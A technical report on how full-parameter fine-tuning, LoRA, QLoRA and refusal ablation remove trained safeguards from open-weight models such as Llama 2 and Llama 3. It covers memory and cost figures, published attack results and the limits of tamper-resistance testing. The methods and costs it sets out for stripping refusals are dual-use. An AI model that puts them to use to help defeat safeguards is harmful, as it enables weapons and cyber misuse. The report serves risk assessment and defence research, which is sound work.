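# Full Fine-Tuning and LoRA as Attacks on the Safeguards of Open-Weight Models

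## Full fine-tuning, LoRA and the safeguards they are used against

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download, which lets them run and modify the model. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that the developer sets by training, and current models have billions of them. Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general model to a particular job, and other people use it to remove the safeguards that the developer built in.

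Attackers can fine-tune away an open-weight model's safeguards in two main ways. Full-parameter fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, commonly less than one percent of the model's size. Both work as attacks, but they need very different hardware and allow different changes to the model. A defence that holds against one may fail against the other.

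Chinese developers currently dominate the open-weight category, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and in July 2026 dozens of technology companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. By the following month, researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, had tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and found that they could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

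### What is left once the weights are public

A company that serves a model through its own interface can use safeguards outside the model. It can filter what users type and what the model produces, check who its customers are, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. None of these measures carries over to a downloaded copy. A filter is a separate program, so a person who runs the model on a private machine can leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien et al., 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model, and points out that nobody can centrally monitor how people use the copies.

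Nor can the developer take a release back. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it serves itself, outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, it had no such option. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the same two points in July 2026 in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*: guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to open weights, and a developer cannot withdraw them. (Amodei was arguing for mandatory safety tests of capable models, open and closed, and against a ban.)

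So the only protection that comes with an open-weight model is what has been trained into its weights. From here on, "safeguard" means a property trained into the weights to limit misuse. Developers have three main ways to produce one.

*Refusal training* teaches a finished model to decline harmful requests. The developer collects human or AI judgements of which answers are safe, then trains the model to favour the safe ones. This changes how the model responds to a harmful request but leaves its knowledge of the subject largely intact.

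In *unlearning*, the developer trains a capable model further to remove chosen knowledge, such as the parts of virology most relevant to weapons, while preserving its other abilities. Researchers disagree about how much of the knowledge this removes, since a model can stop producing an answer but retain the information needed to produce it.

*Filtering of pretraining data* starts earlier. The developer removes hazardous documents before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of words of text and gains most of its core knowledge. The model then can't learn the hazardous material from those documents, though it may still learn it from other sources.

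OpenAI both trained gpt-oss to refuse certain unsafe requests and filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of its pretraining data, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI accepts that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release must include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such an assessment before release.

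A tampering attack is a change to a model's weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while running) made to remove a safeguard. The attacker's task depends on the safeguard. Undoing refusal training means changing the model's habit of refusing, while overcoming data filtering means teaching the model something it doesn't know. Unlearning falls somewhere between, depending on how much of the knowledge remains in the model. A training method that takes little compute, such as LoRA, may therefore not work equally well against all three.

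### How the two kinds of training work

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block passes its input through several matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. To fine-tune a model, a person feeds it examples and measures how far its predictions are from the desired text. Software uses that error to compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each trainable weight to reduce the error. An optimizer then moves the weights slightly in that direction, and the cycle repeats, perhaps for hundreds or thousands of steps. Training changes a released matrix W₀ into W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of all the small changes.

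Full-parameter fine-tuning puts no constraint on ΔW. It can change every entry of every matrix, as well as parameters outside the blocks, such as the embedding table that turns input tokens into vectors.

LoRA restricts ΔW. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a hypothesis: when a large model adapts to a new task, the change its weights need is much simpler than the weights themselves. They therefore wrote the change as a product of two thin matrices:

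W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the model chooses r, called the rank, and normally sets it far below d and k. The product BA is the same size as W₀, so it can change every entry, but not independently, because each column of BA is a weighted sum of the same r columns of B. At rank 1, all the columns of BA are multiples of one another; a higher rank allows a more complicated pattern. The constant α sets the strength of the change, and dividing it by r means the user doesn't have to retune everything when trying a different rank.

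During training, the optimizer updates only A and B, while W₀ stays frozen. W₀ is still used in the computation, and gradients pass through it on their way to A and B. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly as released.

After training, a person can keep A and B in a separate file, called an adapter, and attach it to any copy of the original model. Or they can merge A and B into the model by computing W once and storing it. W has the same shape as W₀ and runs at the same speed. Someone who receives the merged file sees an ordinary set of weights.

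The separate adapter file helps attackers because it is small enough to share easily, so one person can train it and others can download it. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports that an adapter for stripping the refusals from Llama 3 takes up less than 100 MB. A fully fine-tuned copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that shrinks the other large item, the frozen model, by storing its weights at 4 bits each instead of 16. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the method spaces those values to have about equally many weights fall to each. The software handles the weights in groups of 64 and stores one scaling constant per group. These constants would add half a bit per weight, so the method compresses them too, to about an eighth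 of a bit, which saves around 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model. To compute with a matrix, the software expands it back to 16 bits, multiplies, and adds the contribution of the adapter, which stays at 16 bits throughout.

LoRA and QLoRA are forms of parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT). Other PEFT methods include adapter layers (small new layers inside each block), prefix tuning (trained vectors that occupy part of the input), BitFit (training only the bias terms, a tiny fraction of the weights) and ReFT (small learned edits to the internal activations). An attacker's *update class* is the kind of training they use, either full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, or one of these PEFT methods.

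### Counting the trained parameters in Llama 3 8B

Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 32 blocks and a working width of 4,096, with an inner width of 14,336 in the feed-forward part of each block (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Attention, the part of a block that relates words to one another, has 32 heads, each 128 wide. Only 8 heads are used for keys and values, so the key and value matrices have outputs 1,024 wide. Each block has seven matrices, four in attention and three in the feed-forward part.

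For each matrix, full fine-tuning trains inputs × outputs parameters, while LoRA at rank r trains r × (inputs + outputs). The counts at rank 16 are as follows.

| Matrix | Inputs → outputs | Weights in the matrix | Trained by LoRA at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Key | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
| Value | 4,096 → 1,024 | 4,194,304 | 81,920 |
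| Attention output | 4,096 → 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| Up | 4,096 → 14,336 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| Down | 14,336 → 4,096 | 58,720,256 | 294,912 |
| One block | | 218,103,808 | 1,310,720 |
| All 32 blocks | | 6,979,321,856 | 41,943,040 |

The adapter therefore has about 42 million trained parameters, or 0.5% of the model's 8.03 billion. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists that total for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same shape. At 2 bytes each, the trained parameters take up about 84 MB, which is consistent with Volkov's figure. The adapter happens to have exactly as many parameters as the four attention matrices of a single block.

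The blocks hold roughly 7 of the 8 billion weights. Nearly all the rest, a little over a billion, are in two tables that connect the model to its vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words and pieces of words), one at the input and one at the output. Full-parameter training updates these tables, but LoRA usually doesn't.

The share of parameters trained depends on which matrices are adapted and at what rank. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and trained a number of parameters equal to 0.01% of GPT-3's total, while Dettmers and colleagues attached adapters to every linear layer. The count also grows in proportion to the rank. At rank 256, the same seven matrices would need 671 million trained parameters, over 8% of the model.

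### What each kind needs in memory

Fine-tuning runs on graphics processors (GPUs) and is usually limited by their memory. The weights take up only a small part of the memory needed. Adam, the standard optimizer, also stores two running averages for every weight it trains, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. Training usually runs in mixed precision, with 16-bit numbers for the heavy arithmetic and 32-bit numbers for the updates. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) sets out the memory accounting that most later work follows. Each weight needs 2 bytes for its 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit master copy and 4 for each of Adam's two averages, for a total of 16 bytes. The paper's example is GPT-2, whose 1.5 billion weights take up 3 GB as a file and at least 24 GB in training.

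At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 GB of memory. The large data-centre GPUs these experiments use have 80 GB each, so the attacker needs at least 14 of them.

LoRA removes most of this memory, because a frozen weight needs no gradient, master copy or optimizer statistics. Only the few trained parameters need these, at about 16 bytes each. In the Llama 3 8B example, the frozen weights take 16 GB and the adapter adds about 0.7 GB, compared with 128 GB for full training. Memory use then depends mainly on the precision of the frozen model. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports undoing the model's safety training with one GPU and less than $200. It gives the memory needed for a 70-billion-parameter model as 70 to 80 GB at 8 bits per weight and at least 35 GB at 4 bits. The 35 GB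 covers only the weights, at half a byte each.

Published memory totals for full fine-tuning disagree, sometimes by hundreds of gigabytes. Dettmers and colleagues give more than 780 GB for a 65-billion-parameter model, where the ZeRO accounting would give 1,040 GB. Their *QLoRA* presentation slides show why, since they count only 12 bytes per weight, which comes to 780 GB. That includes 2 bytes for the value, 2 for the gradient and 8 for Adam's statistics, but no 32-bit master copy. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about training language models, also treats the master copy as optional. Hu and colleagues report even less memory per weight, with a total of 1.2 TB for GPT-3's 175 billion weights, or less than 7 bytes each.

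| Training a 70-billion-parameter model | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Adam, with 32-bit master copy (Rajbhandari and colleagues' accounting) | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Full, Adam, without it (Dettmers and colleagues) | 12 | 840 GB |
| LoRA, frozen model at 16 bits (Dettmers and colleagues) | 2.2 | 154 GB |
| LoRA, frozen model at 8 bits (Lermen and colleagues) | about 1 | 70–80 GB |
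| QLoRA, frozen model at 4 bits (Dettmers and colleagues) | 0.65 | 46 GB |

The 46 GB in the last row exceeds the 35 GB floor because the slides' figure also includes an adapter, its gradients and its optimizer statistics. The adapter has roughly one parameter for every 40 in the model, five times the share in the Llama 3 8B example.

All these totals leave out activations, which the software must keep from the forward computation to work out gradients. Their size grows with the length and number of the examples processed at once. Rajbhandari and colleagues put them at 60 GB for GPT-2 with 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens. Recomputing most of them when needed cuts that to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation. LoRA needs this kind of memory too. In Dettmers and colleagues' breakdown of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on one example at a time, the frozen 4-bit weights take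 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB, while the gradients passing through take 567 MB, or 18 MB with recomputation. The adapter is so small a part of the total that an attacker can double or quadruple the rank with little effect on memory use.

Offloading is one way to bring full-parameter training closer to the reach of people with modest hardware. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version in which the GPU holds only 16-bit weights, while the 32-bit copy and Adam's statistics sit in the computer's main memory. The CPU updates the weights and sends the new values back to the GPU. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) notes that a later system, ZeRO-Infinity, extends this to solid-state storage. Moving data between devices slows training, and Rajbhandari and colleagues cite an early offloading method that could spend up to half of its training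 time on these transfers.

The other way is to use an optimizer that stores less, such as one set of statistics per group of weights, though training may converge less reliably. Even with no optimizer statistics and no master copy, full fine-tuning would still need 4 bytes per weight, or 280 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. That is a quarter of the standard figure and about six times what QLoRA needs. An attacker with enough money and time can therefore fully fine-tune a model of this size on rented GPUs, but a hobbyist with two gaming cards, which are enough for QLoRA at this size according to its slides, mostly cannot.

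### Whether a test against one class covers the other

Full-parameter training can make any change to the weights, whereas LoRA can make only some. This only partly justifies concluding that a defence which has withstood full-parameter training must also withstand LoRA, and so doesn't need to be tested against LoRA separately.

Full-parameter fine-tuning can in principle produce any setting of a model's weights. This includes every setting that LoRA can produce from the released weights, because merging a LoRA update gives ordinary weights of the original shape. Any change LoRA can make at rank 8 is also possible at rank 16. Hu and colleagues describe LoRA as a generalisation of full fine-tuning because, as the rank rises towards that of the original matrices, LoRA can express roughly everything that full training can, provided the user adapts every matrix and trains the biases too.

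QLoRA fits the scheme with one adjustment, because it trains the adapter with a 4-bit approximation of the model. The formula that Dettmers and colleagues give multiplies the input by the expanded approximation and adds the adapter's contribution, which is equivalent to adding the low-rank update to the expanded matrix. The sum is still a point in F, but its difference from the released weights now includes the rounding error and so may not be low-rank. Adapter layers and prefix tuning do not fit the scheme, because they add parts that the original architecture lacks and that cannot be merged into its weights.

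A safeguard that survived every setting in F would therefore survive every LoRA attack. No safeguard can do this, because F includes the weights the developer had just before refusal training began, as well as those of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about practice. With enough fine-tuning on enough data, an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model, and a defence can at most make this onerous.

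Tamper resistance therefore has to be defined more modestly, as how well a safeguard survives a stated set of attacks. A tester chooses the training data, number of steps, step size and optimizer, runs the training and examines the resulting model. Each run yields one point in F. A few dozen runs show only where full-parameter training ended up under those settings, while the nesting argument is about everywhere it could have ended up.

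Even on the same examples, LoRA and full fine-tuning change the weights differently from the first step, and they can produce quite different models. Let G be the gradient of the error with respect to a matrix W. In full fine-tuning, one plain gradient step of size η changes W by −ηG. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the first step leaves A unchanged and moves B to −η(α/r)GAᵀ, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The change in W is then −η(α/r)²GAᵀA. Because A starts with random values and AᵀA has rank r, the first LoRA step keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along r random directions. In the Llama 3 8B example, that is 16 directions out of 4,096 for most of the matrices. Adam rescales the step but still confines it to those directions.

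Suppose a defence works by leaving the model at weights from which full-parameter training makes slow or unstable progress. This could hinder full-parameter training but not LoRA, because a LoRA run updates the weights in different directions, usually with different step sizes. Failed full-parameter runs, however many, therefore can't rule out that a LoRA run would succeed. If one does, its endpoint is in F even though none of the tester's full-parameter runs reached it.

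Hardware limits are a second reason why full fine-tuning cannot always do what LoRA can. The standard training state for full fine-tuning takes 16 bytes per weight, so a single 80 GB GPU can hold it for a model with 5 billion weights. According to Lermen and colleagues' figures, the same GPU can run LoRA on a model with 70 billion. An attacker who has only that GPU and uses no offloading can therefore attack large models with LoRA that they could not attack with full fine-tuning.

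Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attack varies in step size, length and algorithm, that the choice of training data has a large effect, and that testing every combination would take too much computation. They also report that safety measures that look robust to some tampering threats can fail against others, and that nobody yet has a general account of which attacks are redundant.

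A safeguard that survives LoRA will not necessarily survive full-parameter training. A full update can have a rank in the thousands and can change the vocabulary tables, so a rank-16 adapter cannot express most of the updates that full-parameter training can make. It is less clear how much this extra freedom helps an attacker. Hu and colleagues found that updates of rank one or two were enough to adapt GPT-3 to their tasks, although the matrices had a full rank of 12,288. If removing refusals takes a similarly simple change, full-parameter training has little to add. Teaching a model knowledge that it lost or never had looks like a larger change, so the limit on rank could conceivably protect a safeguard from LoRA but not from full-parameter training.

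## Llama 2 and Llama 3: removing refusals with LoRA for $200 and then for under $3

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, after training it heavily to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes three stages of safety training. Meta first fine-tuned the models on examples of safe answers to hostile prompts. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trained the models to give answers that a separate reward model scored highly for safety. Last, it had the models answer prompts that began with an instruction to be safe and responsible, and trained them to give such answers without the instruction. According to *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), Meta hired over 350 people for the first stage alone.

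In October and November 2023, four papers reported undoing this training by fine-tuning. One used LoRA, two used full-parameter training, and published accounts disagree about which method the fourth used.

### One GPU and less than $200

Lermen and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, carried out the LoRA attack. They fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat on a single rented GPU, with a budget of under $200 per model. One engineer did most of the work, according to the team's post, *LoRA fine-tuning efficiently undoes safety training*.

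The team measured the effect by counting how often the models refused harmful requests. They used AdvBench, an existing set of 520 harmful instructions, and wrote a second set, RefusalBench, with 783 questions in seven categories, including hacking, harassment and weapons. A program marked an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot fulfill your request". On RefusalBench, the original 70B model refused 618 of the 783 questions and the fine-tuned one refused 3. A person then read all 783 of the fine-tuned model's answers and counted 4 refusals. On AdvBench, the fine-tuned model refused 5 of the 520 instructions.

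The model lost no measurable ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, its score went from 0.62 to 0.63, and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 0.82 to 0.83. Fine-tuning also worked better than a simple jailbreak, a prompt written to get round refusals. With the jailbreak, the original models still refused 35 to 55% of AdvBench prompts, while the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none.

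The numbers changed when Lermen and colleagues revised the paper in May 2024. The first version gives a refusal rate below 1% on both benchmarks, and the revision's abstract gives about 1%. On RefusalBench, the fine-tuned model's reported refusals rose from 3 or 4 to 5, and the original model's rose from 618 (79%) to 744 (95%). Refusals are counted by matching stock phrases, so a longer list of phrases could account for a shift of that size. The new baseline makes the attack look slightly more impressive but doesn't change the conclusion.

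The revision also adds 103 questions about copyright, a topic that the fine-tuning data did not cover. With these included, the fine-tuned model refused 1.9% of 886 questions, which implies about a dozen refusals on copyright. The training therefore mostly carried over to the new topic. The team also repeated the attack on Mistral's Mixtral model, whose MMLU score fell slightly, from 0.683 to 0.676.

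Lermen and colleagues did not publish their training data or exact method because they thought the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to make the point. Nobody can rerun the experiment from the paper alone, but other groups independently got similar results, which makes the main finding hard to doubt.

In the revision they also write that they know of no technique that provably removes unsafe capabilities from a language model without compromising it. As a less ambitious goal, they suggest guaranteeing that a model withstands LoRA up to a certain rank. But an attacker could cheaply raise the rank or switch to full-parameter training, which the guarantee would not cover.

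### BadLlama and a disagreement about its method

Several of the same researchers worked on BadLlama, a version of Llama 2-Chat 13B modified to remove refusals. Gade and colleagues report that refusals on AdvBench fell from 99.03% to 2.11%, and to zero when the model had three tries at each prompt. The highest-ranked "uncensored" Llama 2 13B model then on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, refused 13.26% of the prompts.

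Three contractors judged whether each RefusalBench answer was a refusal, so the results did not rely on matching stock phrases. The contractors did not know which model had written which answer, and they disagreed in only 3% of cases. They found that BadLlama followed 99.5% of the instructions in most categories and 90% of those asking for hate speech.

The cost was again under $200. *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), an earlier post by the same group, puts it at about $160 and compares it with the cost of pretraining. Meta used 368,640 GPU-hours to pretrain the 13B model, which would cost about $553,000 at $1.50 an hour. Removing the refusals therefore cost less than 1/2,700 as much as pretraining.

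It is unclear whether BadLlama used LoRA. Gade and colleagues write that the cost was below $200 "even without any" parameter-efficient techniques, which suggests full-parameter training, but Volkov, in the group's follow-up paper, describes the same work as 8-bit QLoRA. The price doesn't show which method was used. Full training of 13 billion weights needs about 208 GB of memory by the standard accounting, so three 80 GB GPUs would be enough, and $200 would rent them for about 44 hours at $1.50 per GPU-hour. BadLlama therefore shows how cheap it was to remove refusals in 2023, but it can't be used to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning.

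### Full-parameter removals in the same months

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked eight models from five organisations by updating every weight, using 100 training examples and about one GPU-hour. The models all had 7 or 13 billion parameters. The researchers then asked each model 200 harmful questions from three categories that were absent from the training data. Llama 2-Chat had answered none of these questions before the attack. Afterwards, the 7B version answered 98.5% and the 13B version 99.5%. The other six models had answered between 8% and 25.5% before the attack, and answered between 98% and 99.5% afterwards.

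Even with only 50 training examples, Llama 2-Chat 13B answered 93% of the test questions. The training data consisted of single English questions and answers, but the change carried over to other languages and to later turns of a conversation. When the team translated the test questions, the attacked 13B model answered 98.5% of them in Chinese and 92.5% in French. It was still giving unsafe answers at the second turn in 28 of 30 trial conversations. Its average over six ability benchmarks fell from 55.8 to 55.1, with the largest loss in mathematics, while the 7B model's average didn't fall.

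In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 2-Chat 7B. They tested it on 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers scoring 5 rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after training on 10 harmful examples, and to about 80% after training on 50 or 100. The smallest attack took five gradient steps. Qi and colleagues concluded that current safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

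Qi and colleagues also found that the training data needn't be harmful. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share from 0.3% to 16.1%. All these results come from full-parameter fine-tuning; the paper covers PEFT methods in an appendix.

| Paper | Update class | Llama 2-Chat model | What the team measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
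| Lermen and colleagues, first version | LoRA | 70B | Refusals on RefusalBench | 79% | 0.4% |
| Gade and colleagues | Accounts disagree | 13B | Refusals on AdvBench | 99% | 2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Full-parameter | 13B | Harmful questions answered | 0% | 99.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | Full-parameter | 7B | Answers with the top harm score | 0.3% | 80% |

LoRA and full fine-tuning both clearly work, but the table doesn't show which works better. Yang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both fully fine-tuned the 7B model on 100 examples, yet Yang's team reports a success rate of 98.5% and Qi's reports 80%. The two teams used different questions, training runs and definitions of success, and those choices affect the results more than any visible difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

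The two attacks differ in the size of the models they were used on. Yang and colleagues left the largest Llama 2 model, at 70B parameters, for future work because of hardware limits. Their machine had eight 80 GB GPUs, which provide little more than half the memory needed to fully train a model of that size. Lermen and colleagues attacked the same model with one GPU.

Full-parameter attacks were not necessarily more expensive than LoRA attacks in 2023. Yang and colleagues' full-parameter attack took one GPU-hour, which costs $1.50 at the rate Gade and colleagues assume, far less than the $200 for BadLlama. Yang and colleagues trained on only 100 examples, whereas the Palisade teams, according to Volkov, used about 18,000 for BadLlama and 5,000 for the 70B work. The cost depends largely on the amount of training, while the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA determines how many GPUs the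 attacker needs at once.

### Badllama 3: minutes instead of hours

In July 2024 Volkov, also at Palisade Research, did the same to Llama 3. Using QLoRA on one A100, a data-centre GPU, removing the refusals took 5 minutes and cost under $0.50 for the 8B model, and took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50 for the 70B model. The 8B attack also ran in 30 minutes on the free tier of Google Colab, a browser-based service that provides GPUs. Volkov estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

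Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to train one. Volkov notes that after 20 days, someone had publicly released a high-quality version of Llama 3 70B with its refusals removed.

Volkov credits three advances for making these runs possible on one GPU:

| Advance | What it reduces | Volkov's figure |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Number of trained parameters | 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer |
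| Quantisation | Size of the frozen model | 4 times smaller |
| Faster kernels | Training time | 8 times shorter |

Kernels are the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU. Faster kernels schedule the work better and make better use of the GPU's different levels of memory, so the GPU spends less time waiting for data.

LoRA and quantisation mainly save memory. Training has three parts that take roughly equal amounts of computation: running the model forward, passing gradients back through its layers, and working out the gradient for each weight. LoRA avoids most of the third part but still needs the other two, so it saves about a third of the computation. Volkov overstates this saving by suggesting that LoRA cuts the cost of training along with the number of trained parameters. Quantisation adds a little computation, but it can make an attack possible on a machine with limited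 memory. The free GPU on Colab has 16 GB of memory, which Llama 3 8B would fill by itself at 16 bits per weight. At 4 bits, the model takes up about 4 GB.

A full-parameter attack on a 70B model need not cost many times more than a LoRA attack. It needs many GPUs, but they would share the work and finish sooner. If they ran efficiently, the total GPU time would be perhaps one and a half times that of a LoRA attack. The greater obstacles are getting that many connected GPUs at once and knowing how to run training across them.

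The price of removing refusals from a 70B model fell from under $200 to under $2.50 between the two papers, a factor of about 80 if both upper limits are treated as the actual prices. LoRA can't explain the fall, since Lermen and colleagues were already using it on a quantised model. Faster kernels account for a factor of 8, according to Volkov. At least part of the rest arises because the $200 budget also covered generating the training data, according to the revised paper, whereas Volkov reused data from the earlier projects and counted only GPU time.

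Volkov also tried two newer methods, which reduced the times to about 1 minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B. One was ReFT, which trains 10 to 30 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The other removes a "refusal direction" from the model and requires no training. Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of 2 to 10 in 2025.

### What refusal rates leave out

Almost all these results are refusal rates or attack success rates, the latter being the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with. Neither measures how dangerous the model has become. Volkov points out that the attack success rate records whether the model tried to answer, so a model that produced gibberish could score very well.

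Refusals are also hard to count accurately. Gade and colleagues describe "deflections", in which the model doesn't refuse but carries out a slightly different and often harmless task. A phrase search counts these as successes for the attacker. Yang and colleagues found the opposite problem, answers that open by calling the request illegal and then fulfil it, so they checked answers by hand after an automatic filter. When Gade and colleagues had a person rate how useful the answers were, BadLlama scored between "moderately" and "very" helpful, which is less striking than its 99.5% compliance.

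Refusal rates also depend on which questions are asked. AdvBench has 24 prompts that are slight variations on how to build a bomb, and none on making biological weapons. Volkov counted 11 ways of measuring attack success in the literature, 8 of which used their own sets of prompts. A refusal rate of 1% in one paper and 2% in another therefore can't show which attack was better.

The tests of general ability have a similar gap. Nearly all of them are multiple-choice, so they show that the model still recognises correct answers but give little evidence of how well it writes them. An attack could damage the model's prose or its reasoning over a long answer without lowering its MMLU score.

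### Removal at 405 billion parameters and beyond

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure some of what refusal rates miss. The team, at FAR.AI, released software that removes a model's safeguards and tests it before and after. It records three things:

- **Compliance:** how often the model goes along with open-ended requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, as judged by an automatic grader called StrongREJECT.
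- **Knowledge:** accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of proxy knowledge for the same three fields, on which guessing gives 25%.
- **Quality:** how good the model's answers to harmless trivia questions are, according to another language model.

The team tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion. The software supports both full-parameter training and LoRA, but the team used LoRA for every fine-tuned model in the paper.

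For the 405B model, LoRA fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples raised compliance from 3% to 80% for the biological requests, from 6% to 86% for chemical, and from 5% to 87% for cyber. Accuracy on the biology part of WMDP was 85% before and after the attack, so neither the safety training nor the attack had removed the model's knowledge of biology.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply compliance by accuracy to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The attack raises the biology estimate from about 0.03 to 0.68 for the 405B model and from about 0.01 to 0.33 for the 1B model. Larger models gain more because they have more knowledge to release. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is rough. The WMDP questions are harmless in themselves, and a model that answers them correctly may still do worse on a dangerous request.

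Ordinary fine-tuning weakened safeguards nearly as much as fine-tuning intended to remove them. Training Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 1,000 safe examples, many of them explicit refusals, raised its compliance with biological requests from 0% to 86%. For the 405B model, compliance reached 77%. Qi and colleagues had found a similar but smaller effect with full-parameter fine-tuning, so users can remove safeguards by accident with either method.

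The 405B run fitted on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, which have 640 GB of memory in total. The model's weights would take up 810 GB at 16 bits each, so the team stored them at 8 bits, or about 405 GB, and trained an adapter on top. Full-parameter training would have needed about 6,500 GB by the standard accounting, or at least 81 H100s. The paper reports the hardware but not the price. As a rough guide, Volkov's 70B figure implies a rental rate of at most $3.33 an hour for an A100. Eight GPUs at that rate would cost about $27 an hour, and H100s generally cost more.

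In 2026, researchers also used LoRA to remove refusals from other models, including 32B and 70B models in TamperBench, a benchmark discussed later. The difference in hardware between full fine-tuning and LoRA grows with model size. For a model with a trillion parameters, the standard training state for full fine-tuning would need 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 GPUs with 80 GB each. Leaving out the 32-bit master copy of the weights reduces this to 12 terabytes, or 150 GPUs. Even without optimizer statistics, the weights and gradients would fill 50 GPUs.

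With LoRA, the frozen weights would take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits, which requires two eight-GPU machines. At 4 bits they would take up 500 GB and fit on one, leaving 140 GB for the adapter and activations. Dombrowski and colleagues also expect that supporting quantised models could let their software handle more than a trillion parameters. At this size, companies, governments and well-funded groups could realistically do full-parameter training, while anyone who can rent a single large machine could still use LoRA.

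### Why a small change is enough

An adapter with less than one percent as many parameters as the model can undo months of safety training because refusal is a very small part of what the model has learned. Gade and colleagues compare safety training to a fence around abilities the model still has.

At each point in its computation, Llama 3 8B represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Researchers have found that these arrows differ on average between harmful and harmless requests, and that much of what controls refusal lies along a single direction in the space. Strengthening the arrows along this direction makes the model refuse a lot, while removing that part of them stops it refusing and leaves most of its other behaviour unchanged. Volkov credits this finding to a 2024 publication by Andy Arditi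 and colleagues, as do Dombrowski and colleagues.

An attacker can remove the refusal direction permanently by editing the weights, a method called refusal ablation. The edit changes each matrix that feeds into the activations so that its output has no component along the refusal direction. For any one matrix, this is a rank-one change, the simplest kind that LoRA can express. Refusal ablation also changes the embedding table, which LoRA usually leaves alone, so a typical LoRA can't reproduce the edit exactly. Still, the method shows that low rank is little obstacle to removing refusals, and that the extra freedom of full fine-tuning is mostly unnecessary.

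Dombrowski and colleagues applied both methods to the same Llama models. The figures below are percentages. Compliance was measured on biological requests, and "LoRA" refers to LoRA fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples.

| Model | Compliance as released | After LoRA | After ablation | Quality as released | After LoRA | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 58 | 67 | 80 | 58 | 81 |
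| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 70 | 85 | 89 | 74 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 73 | 98 | 93 | 70 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 78 | 99 | 97 | 84 | 98 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 80 | – | 97 | 92 | – |

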